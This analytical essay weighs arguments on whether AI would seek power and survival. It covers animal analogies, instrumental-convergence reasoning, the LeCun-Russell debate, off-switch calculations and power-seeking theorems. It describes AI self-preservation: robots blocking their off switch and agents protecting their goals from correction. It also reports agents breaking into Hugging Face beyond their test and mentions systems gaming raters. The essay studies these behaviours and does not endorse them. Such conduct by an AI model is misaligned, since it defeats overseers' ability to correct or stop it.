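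It is harder to tell whether women lack the urge to dominate, or just have less of it or fewer chances to act on it. Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish (2020) studied European monarchies from the fifteenth century to the early twentieth and found that states under queens took part in wars more often than states under kings. They tried to isolate the effect of the monarch's sex by using accidents of birth, such as whether the previous ruler's first child was a boy. Neighbours attacked some queens because they thought them weak, but married queens were also more likely than married kings to be the attackers. The finding suggests that conquest depends on more than a desire for it, but it doesn't show that women want conquest as much as men do, because a queen's position gave her reasons to fight whatever her temperament, and her generals were men.

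Using women as a model for machines has a further problem. The psychologist Anne Campbell argued that women avoid physical risk partly because, in ancestral conditions, a child whose mother died was unlikely to survive. On this view, women's relative peacefulness is an adaptation, so Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines" relies on a restraint produced by an evolutionary history that machines lack. His example counts against the claim that all intelligent beings want to conquer, but it gives no reason to expect an intelligence without evolved motives to resemble a woman more than a man.

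### The Siberian foxes

The best evidence that selection can reduce aggression comes from a fox farm near Novosibirsk. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team tested each pup repeatedly by offering it food while trying to stroke it. Some pups fled or bit, some put up with handling, and a few whined for attention and licked the experimenter's hand. The team bred only the tamest, roughly 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females.

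Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, published the results in 1999. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were in the friendliest class, called the elite. By the twentieth it was 35 per cent, and after 30 to 35 generations it was between 70 and 80 per cent. The foxes lived in cages and had little contact with people outside the tests, so ordinary taming is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers also bred another line for hostility to humans, and those foxes became fiercer.

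Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the founding foxes were less wild than usually described. They descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already been selecting for manageable foxes for decades. Lord and colleagues mainly challenged the popular claim that selection for tameness produced floppy ears and patchy coats as by-products, noting that some of these traits were already present on the Canadian farms. Their criticism makes the experiment a less impressive re-creation of how wolves became dogs, but the foxes still became tamer during the experiment.

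Belyaev's fox experiment offers limited evidence about intelligence because he didn't select for it. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that pups from the tame line followed human pointing as well as dog puppies did, and better than pups from an unselected line. This could be because they were less afraid of the person pointing. Either way, the foxes lost much of their hostility to people without losing this ability. This doesn't fully support the claim in Quillette that domestication has made animals both tamer and, in some fashion, smarter. Domestic animals also generally have smaller brains than their wild relatives. The breeding test didn't measure whether tame foxes compete less with other foxes, which would be closer to dominance. Whether people select AI systems in anything like this way is a separate dispute.

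### Gorillas and colonised peoples

Believers in AI doom use biological comparisons as well. Stuart Russell called one of them the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas and humans descend from common ancestors, but humans became far more capable, and now the survival of gorillas depends on what humans decide, even though gorillas are stronger. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future if they built machines much more capable than themselves.

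Boudry considers this comparison projection, since gorillas and humans both evolved, and he asks in Human Progress why AIs would "want to dominate the world". The usual reply is that people who clear a forest for farmland want the land and have no wish to dominate the gorillas living there. On this account, harm requires only a large difference in capability and a conflict over resources.

Actual gorillas support the reply fairly well, though hunting and Ebola have also killed many of them, in addition to the harm from habitat loss. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the number of Grauer's gorillas, which live in the eastern Congo, had fallen from about 17,000 to under 4,000 in twenty years, though a later survey put the surviving population higher. War had brought armed groups and miners into the forest. They dug for minerals used in electronics and shot gorillas for food,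 and it seems very unlikely that any of them cared about dominating the gorillas.

Boudry can still answer, correctly, that the miners were hungry and wanted money, and that both motives have an evolutionary history. Even without a dominance drive, the gorilla comparison requires some goal that brings the stronger party into the forest. LeCun denies that machines will have such a goal. According to The Decoder, he holds that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans. Defenders of the AI doom argument need a reason to think that AI would compete for those resources anyway. They usually argue that resources are useful for almost any goal, which the gorilla comparison can't establish.

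The reply also leaves out the condition that the stronger party must care too little to stop. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, and their numbers have been rising, because rangers protect them and tourists pay to see them. Humans are as far ahead of mountain gorillas as they are of Grauer's gorillas, but the people around the two groups differ in what they want and can enforce. This fits Russell's point about dependence well. If one party can override another, the weaker party's fate depends on the stronger party's goals, whether or not those goals evolved. Boudry would add that an agent might have no lasting goals, in which case a difference in capability could be harmless. Humans also have an advantage that gorillas lacked, because we design the machines and can test them first.

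The comparison with colonised peoples is weaker. Boudry mentions the case of Indigenous Americans, who faced European societies that had superior technology. Both sides had the same kind of minds, so the case can't show what happens when one side is more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers and defeated the Aztecs with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. This is decent evidence that a small force with a few advantages can bring down a much larger society, especially a divided one, regardless of why the force came.

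The conquistadors wanted gold, titles and people to work for them, and some certainly enjoyed ruling. Without those motives, it isn't clear that anyone would have crossed the Atlantic, so Boudry's objection is much stronger here than it is against the gorilla problem. The analogy holds up best for the epidemics, which were the deadliest part of the conquest and which, for the most part, nobody intended. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimated that the population of the Americas fell by about 90 per cent between 1492 and 1600, from roughly 60 million to 6 million, and introduced diseases caused much of that decline. The epidemics show that contact with a more powerful society can be catastrophic without malice, but they spread because the newcomers carried germs, and a separate argument is needed to establish what the equivalent would be for a machine.

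### From evolved animals to machines

Female Asian elephants are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate. But such examples can't show how often machines would seek power, because every animal and person in these studies is a product of natural selection. This is a problem both for Hillis's inference from ambitious humans to ambitious machines and for LeCun and Zador's from placid elephants to placid machines, since the elephants' placidity has evolutionary causes too. If de Silva and colleagues are right, those causes include having enough to eat without fighting for it. Machines don't eat, so the corresponding question is whether competing with us would help them achieve their goals.

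## The argument that any goal gives reason to survive

The main reply to the false-analogy objection starts from the facts that machines need electricity and computer chips to run and can't finish a job after someone switches them off. Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, worked out this argument several years before Shermer and Pinker answered the Edge question. It requires no motive beyond whatever goal the machine already has.

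### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any system that seeks a goal will try to protect itself, guard its goals against change, improve itself and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that, however it is built, picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so letting someone unplug it would be a very bad choice given that goal. Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends.

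Omohundro also thought that such systems would become more rational over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off, even by their own standards. A system that can rewrite its own software has reason to remove flaws like this. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Bostrom was less sure that machines would remove all such flaws, because an agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to fix them.

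*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes five instrumental goals that would help with a wide range of final goals, and discusses when the reasons for pursuing them no longer apply.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The goal doesn't extend into the future, or a copy can do the work |
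| Keeping its final goals | A later self with other goals won't pursue the present ones | Others will reward a change of goals or punish a refusal |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions make success more likely | Expert advice is available, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
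| More resources | Matter, energy and computing time are useful for almost anything | The agent can't use them cheaply, or strong rivals already hold them |

Bostrom thought that keeping its goals was more basic than survival for a software agent. A program that can copy itself may lose nothing when one copy stops, but it loses a great deal if someone changes the goals of all the copies. People tend to feel the opposite because survival is usually one of their final goals. If Bostrom had simply projected human psychology onto machines, he probably would not have described an agent that protects its goals but is indifferent to its own death.

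Bostrom made a similar argument about resources. A machine could turn spare matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or defences, all of which would help with goals that have nothing to do with status. It could therefore have reason to acquire more than a modest amount, even without the desire for status, mates and friends that leads people to accumulate much of what they own.

He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. Omohundro invited the misunderstanding by telling his audience that the chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". But he always allowed for exceptions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) defines drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts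 them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is more cautious still. It argues that staying in operation may become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

### Where the two sides agree

Bostrom's paper is also the source of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

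The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what is good and still not care. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without forming them.

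Bostrom doubts that machines will have human motives for much the same reason Pinker does. He wrote that it would not be surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of those things for their own sake. Pinker, LeCun and Zador also hold some version of the orthogonality thesis, so both sides agree that intelligence does not by itself bring a love of power. They disagree about what a machine would do to reach an ordinary goal, and about which goals real machines will have.

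*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of arguing that hostile goals are possible and then treating them as likely. The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom stated in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a machine a particular goal might be hard in practice. But he also thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare, and he offered little argument for this. The most capable systems so far have learned from human writing and are not much like a machine that cares only about pi.

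### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI doom uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon find the claim about losing control plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, which covers the full range of human mental abilities and more. They find the claim about goals plausible if it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone has already set. An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises, so they try each meaning in both premises.

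If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt that it can be combined with any goal. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, and a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything could presumably do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, they doubt that people would lose control of the machine. Go-playing programs are already superhuman at Go and threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to start thinking about bribes, power supplies and people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the game would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

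In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that the machine can have all of those thoughts but will judge them by the goal it already has. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always mean fewer of them, so it doesn't switch. It could accept that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still respond, in Häggström's words, "Yes, but so what".

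He allows exceptions, as Bostrom does. In one, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers 10^17 paperclips in return. The maximizer rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality demands as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine might convert human bodies into something that feels more pleasure.

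The reply works well for a machine with a single precise goal. But Häggström thinks that people change their goals partly because they don't clearly understand what their final goals are. A system that picked up partly inconsistent goals in training might be more like a person than like his maximizer. Reflection could then change what it pursues, though not necessarily for the better. Müller and Cannon also concede that a purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection therefore weakens one argument for AI doom more than it weakens the overall case that AI is dangerous.

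### Knowing what people meant

Pinker similarly claims that a machine brilliant enough to be dangerous would understand its instructions. In his view, a machine that killed everyone because someone asked for paperclips would have misread the request, and a system that misreads simple requests isn't very intelligent. Müller and Cannon mention a version of this argument called the "singularity paradox", which is that people fear a machine that is superintelligent yet too stupid to have common sense.

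Defenders of AI doom answer that the machine in the story knows what its makers meant but has a different goal. Similarly, a tax adviser who exploits a loophole usually understands what the legislators intended. Boudry has said that the single-minded pursuit of one objective would count as stupid by most standards. Bostrom could accept the word "stupid", because the danger depends on how well the machine plans, whatever we call its goal.

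Pinker can still reasonably respond that a machine's understanding helps its engineers. Once a machine can work out what people mean, its makers can try to make doing what they mean its goal. Language models already follow loosely worded requests, mostly without taking them to absurd extremes, so the paperclip story describes them poorly. It remains unclear whether training gives a system the goal of doing what people meant or the goal of getting good ratings from them. The two goals could lead to different behavior wherever the raters are easy to fool.

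### The coffee robot in numbers

A numerical example helps show what the means-end argument assumes. Suppose Russell's robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and values nothing else. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can prevent this, say by locking a door, but doing so would reduce the value it achieves by 0.02.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Prevent the switch-off: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

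The robot does better by preventing the switch-off, and the calculation includes no term for fear, pride or a wish to live. Interfering is the better choice whenever it loses less value than the chance of a switch-off multiplied by the value of the task. If that chance were 1 per cent, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone, because the expected value would be 0.99, compared with 0.98 if it interfered.

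Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.5 for interfering. Preventing the switch-off then yields 0.48, and the robot leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.08 would have the same effect. The robot is just as intelligent as before and its objective still rewards delivering coffee, so the result depends entirely on what else is in the objective. One example can't show how many objectives favour interference, which later theorems on power-seeking address.

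The penalty also has to cover everything the robot might do. If it applies to locking the door but not to hiding the switch, and hiding the switch reduces the robot's reward by 0.03, the robot hides the switch and gets 0.97.

### LeCun and Russell on Facebook

When LeCun posted his and Zador's article on Facebook in 2019, several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. A commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never directly addressed the claim that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Russell then described the coffee robot as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state, its actions affect the chances of reaching each next state, and some outcomes bring a reward. Russell's robot gets a reward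 only for coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He pointed out that the best strategy includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a switch-off. (A tiny chance is enough because pressing the button costs nothing in his version.)

Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine-learning researcher, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers. He said the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said nobody would be stupid enough to give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or incompetent enough to leave out a way of adding new safeguards later. He also argued that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses, and that a second machine designed only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing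 power.

LeCun is right that a robot has nothing left to protect once it has delivered the coffee, but only if it is certain that it delivered the right one. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking that it has done so, because it can never be completely certain. Similarly, if success is worth 1 to the coffee robot and it is 99 per cent sure that it succeeded, it can still gain up to 0.01 by staying on. It would resist being switched off if resisting had no downside, but would accept it if resisting lowered its expected score by 0.02.

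Zador questioned whether disabling the human would be the best strategy. He argued that people would retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to fear them could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador later compared the killer robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, answers 642 and −638. He thought this kind of solution was valid but unnatural, and that killing seems natural to people because humans default to it. He may be right that killing is an unnatural way to protect the off switch, but his own force field would also take control away from people, even though it involves no killing.

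LeCun also compared building a machine without safeguards to building a car without brakes. He argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. But an orangutan may be unable to plan far enough ahead, or may have little to gain from ruling other orangutans. Richard Mallah objected in the same thread that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

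Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. Russell said people do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The episode is evidence that competent engineers choose bad objectives, and that they can replace those objectives while they still control the machine.

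LeCun then suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so whenever bad effects appear. They perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity and somehow impossible to correct. Bostrom's argument about keeping final goals bears on that risk, because a machine that protects its goals would resist correction much as the coffee robot resists being switched off. LeCun's plan therefore needs an objective that gives the machine reason to accept corrections, as the penalty of 0.5 did, and the designers have to get that part right before the machine can resist them.

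Bengio thought the dispute depended on whether people can make the objectives of powerful machines match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1 per cent would mean about 8 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Bengio also worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

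### A robot that is unsure of its goal

In the same thread, Bengio praised Russell's approach to the problem, which relies on machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, analyses a simple case. A robot is trying to do what its owner values but doesn't know how much she would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 1 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −1.

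- Act at once: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −1) = 0.20
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let her decide: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.60

If the owner knows what she wants, she will permit the good action and stop the bad one. The robot does best by leaving the off switch working, because it can learn about its own goal from her decision to use it. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to let her switch it off. This is a clear exception to Russell's broader statement, which LeCun quoted in the thread, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself.

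How long the robot keeps deferring depends on its doubt and on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.6 − *e*, and the robot should do so as long as *e* is below 0.4. But if the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.90 and deferring is worth 0.95 − *e*, so it would override an owner who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. This may be fine if the robot's confidence is justified. But if its designers gave it mistaken assumptions about what people want, it could become confident and wrong, and would then stop deferring to the person who could correct it.

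### Two senses of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry attributes the assumption that machines will have persistent goals to an ambiguity in the word "goal", which people use for both the drives of an evolved creature and the narrow target of a computer program. He thinks defenders of the AI doom argument shift from the second meaning to the first without noticing.

His best example is that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though, as he writes in Human Progress, "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". Omohundro also used chess as an example but reached the opposite conclusion.

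Both claims are right, because they are about different machines. A chess engine compares positions on a board. It has no representation of a plug or an owner, and no move that would affect either. Omohundro's robot has a model of the world outside the game and can act in it. The means-end argument doesn't imply that an ordinary engine would protect itself, so the engine's failure to do so doesn't refute it. But the engine shows that a system can be much better than any human at reaching its goal without having any tendency to preserve itself.

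The argument applies only if the goal extends past the moment of shutdown. The system must also foresee the shutdown, be able to prevent it, and gain more than it loses by doing so. These conditions are much weaker than those in Boudry's description of an evolved creature. An agent with a ten-hour job has a reason to keep running until the job is done, even if it has no sense of self and no goals after that.

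LeCun had made a point like Boudry's in 2019, when he wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out the task without regard to that objective. This is less true of the agents that companies build now, which plan and carry out long sequences of actions. METR, an organization that tests such agents, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the agent runs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Finishing a long task requires an agent to keep working towards the same result through many steps and setbacks, though it doesn't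 prove that the agent has a goal in Boudry's stronger sense.

Simple safeguards also work less well on longer tasks. Suppose the coffee robot's job takes ten hours, with a 10 per cent chance each hour that someone switches it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it finishes with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Blocking the switch for the whole job still yields 0.48 after the penalty of 0.5, so a penalty that was large enough for a quick coffee no longer works. Boudry's proposed safeguard, which sets the reward to zero for any resistance, does better because the robot gains nothing by resisting. But developers of language-model agents can't simply write that rule into the system's goals. They have to hope that training produces a system that accepts shutdown even in situations the training never covered.

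Some commenters on Boudry's essay brought up the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigators reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. Unlike a chess engine, which only chooses moves, these agents went outside their test for something that would help them with it, much as the means-end argument predicts. One reader called this "functional self-preservation", which goes further than the evidence. The break-in gave the agents access that their task didn't call for, but it doesn't show that they would have resisted a shutdown or had any aim beyond the test.

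Boudry also cites Eric Drexler, who writes about the future of AI and has pointed out that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear. Such a system seems to contain no lasting entity to preserve. Bostrom's account allows for this, because he expected that advanced software might not divide into lasting individuals, and that its goals might be the only thing that continued. Short-lived models that work from the same instructions and notes could in principle keep a project going in that way, though a project that continues only because people keep restarting it is still easy to stop.

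The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, defends talk of AI drives as useful and predictive. Boudry replies that the group assumes each system's aims are coherent enough to make it a single agent. Experiments can partly settle this dispute. If a system has a goal in the sense the means-end argument requires, anyone who knows the goal should be able to predict what the system will do in new circumstances, including when someone threatens to switch it off, as researchers have since done with language models. If a small change in the prompt's wording reverses the system's behaviour, Boudry's description is probably better.

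## What the formal results prove

The coffee example shows that one goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, but not how many goals would. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with theorems. Their work bears directly on the false-analogy objection because the theorems assume nothing about psychology. If agents with arbitrary goals mostly avoid shutdown, someone can expect a machine to do so without attributing human traits to it.

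The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The final version, from 2021, cites LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from anthropomorphizing machines. It concludes that the tendency to seek power comes instead from symmetries in an agent's surroundings.

### Rewards on a board

The formal results concern Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. Such a process is like a board game for one player, with the squares as states. What can happen next depends only on the current square, however the player got there. Each square has a reward, which the player collects on every turn spent there.

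The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward three turns away is worth an eighth of the same reward now (0.5^3). At γ close to 1, each turn of waiting reduces a reward's value only slightly. A policy gives a move for every square, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible. Turner and colleagues keep the board fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which moves are usually optimal.

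A robot can shut down, or it can stay on and move permanently to the kitchen, the garage or the garden, which makes four possible outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the robot's goals might draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties are then practically impossible, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The robot prefers shutdown with probability 1/4. With probability 3/4, it has to stay on to get what it most values, even though it has no fear of shutdown. With 99 rooms instead of three, the probability that it has to stay on would be 99 per cent.

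Turner and colleagues don't need the random draw. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The highest value, 10, goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to a room in the other 18. They use "most reward functions" to describe this kind of count, taken over every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. "Most" is a little generous, because their definition requires only that a move be better in at least as many shuffles as it is worse.

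The proof pairs each shuffle in which shutdown is best with the shuffle made by swapping shutdown's value with the kitchen's, in which the kitchen is best. Different shuffles have different partners, so shutdown can't be best in more shuffles than the kitchen is. The same argument works on any board where the options after one move include a copy of the options after another.

From this, Turner and colleagues derive two main results about behaviour. The first is that moves that keep more options open tend to be optimal at every discount rate, but only if the environment has a rather exact symmetry. The second has conditions that are easier to meet, and it concerns an agent so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. Such an agent tends to head for the parts of the environment with more possible endings. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a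 ghost is waiting on the left, going left leads straight to one "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem treats shutdown much like standing still. It also implies that a patient robot will tend not to stay forever on any particular spot in a room. Shutdown differs in that the robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else. The same reasoning can favour caution. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, since that would reduce its options.

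They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward for the current state)

The average runs over possible reward functions. Subtracting the current reward leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets the value of shutdown, which averages 1/2. A hallway leading to the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

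A move that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move towards less power is optimal twice as often. The same numbers arise on a simple map where one road leads to a hub from which a robot can reach any of three rooms, and another leads more quickly to just two of them. A very slightly impatient robot takes the quicker road whenever its favourite room is one of those two, which happens two times in three.

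These results answer one form of the objection by showing that shutdown avoidance can be derived from assumptions that don't involve instinct, emotion or ancestry. But Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can observe in full, and an agent that always acts optimally. They only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their use of "most" also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards.

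### Goals that are not random

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. The four-outcome example shows how much this can matter. In the table, values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 unless noted otherwise in the row.

| Assumption about the robot's values | Chance that it does best by staying on |
|---|---|
| All four outcomes independent | 75% |
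| The same, but staying on costs 0.25 | about 50% |
| Shutdown always worth 0.9 | 27% |
| Shutdown always worth 0 | 100% |
| The three rooms always equal in value to one another | 50% |

The 27 per cent is the chance that at least one room is worth more than 0.9, or 1 − 0.9^3. Designers might produce a robot like this if they had mostly succeeded in making it content to stop. The row in which shutdown is worth nothing describes Russell's robot, which gets no reward if it is shut down before it delivers the coffee. The last row shows that a robot that values all the rooms equally gains nothing from being able to choose among them.

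An engineer who trains a robot to fetch coffee and stop when told does not choose its goals at random. Assuming random goals is a way to represent ignorance, and it is a reasonable starting point only for someone who thinks training tells us very little about which goals a system will end up with.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, but he reaches a much less alarming conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, that a value a certain distance above the average is as likely as one the same distance below, and that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others.

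Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options when no further choice follows. If staying on led to one fixed future and shutdown to another, the chance of staying on would be 50 per cent. The extra 25 percentage points in the four-outcome example come entirely from the later choice among rooms.

When there are more options, or more than one stage, he finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia's liking for each world follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about how much Sia values an act then has a standard deviation of

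σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of the act's possible results)

The expected value of an act with a certain result has a standard deviation of σ. For a coin toss between two results, the figure is √(0.25 + 0.25)σ, or about 0.71σ, because a good result and a bad one partly cancel out. This makes the coin toss less likely to be either the best or the worst of several acts. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the effect is modest. Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow sees no reason to think that survival usually leaves less to chance. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping it running may well leave more to chance than ending it.

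Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Changing leads to one world, while keeping leads to whichever of two other worlds Sia likes better. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, it will prefer to keep its desires two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

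The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes, the first is the best only a quarter of the time, so Sia waits with probability 3/4. The example of the robot and the rooms has the same structure.

Sia's bias towards having choices does not imply a bias towards survival, even though a destroyed agent makes no more choices. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or it can play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible plans, so an agent with random desires is more likely to risk its life by playing than to take the safe option.

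The example proves that the two biases are different, but not that they usually conflict. In the ordinary case, where an operator is about to switch a machine off, the machine keeps its choices available by staying on. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often a bias towards choices would favour survival, which depends on the situations people put machines in.

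Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try for it, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little sacrifice. Gallow points out that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. He thinks people who test the argument on the first few goals they think of are also projecting human-like desires onto an alien intelligence. This is a more careful version of Pinker's objection, and it applies to reassuring examples as much as to alarming ones.

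### What counts as more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the claim about power than Gallow does. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four exact definitions of "wider" and asks which of two positions a random agent would choose.

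| One position gives more power than another if it offers | A random agent |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | is more likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to do better in every direction | is almost certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some more | is at least as likely as not to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with room to do better in every direction | is more likely than not to choose it |

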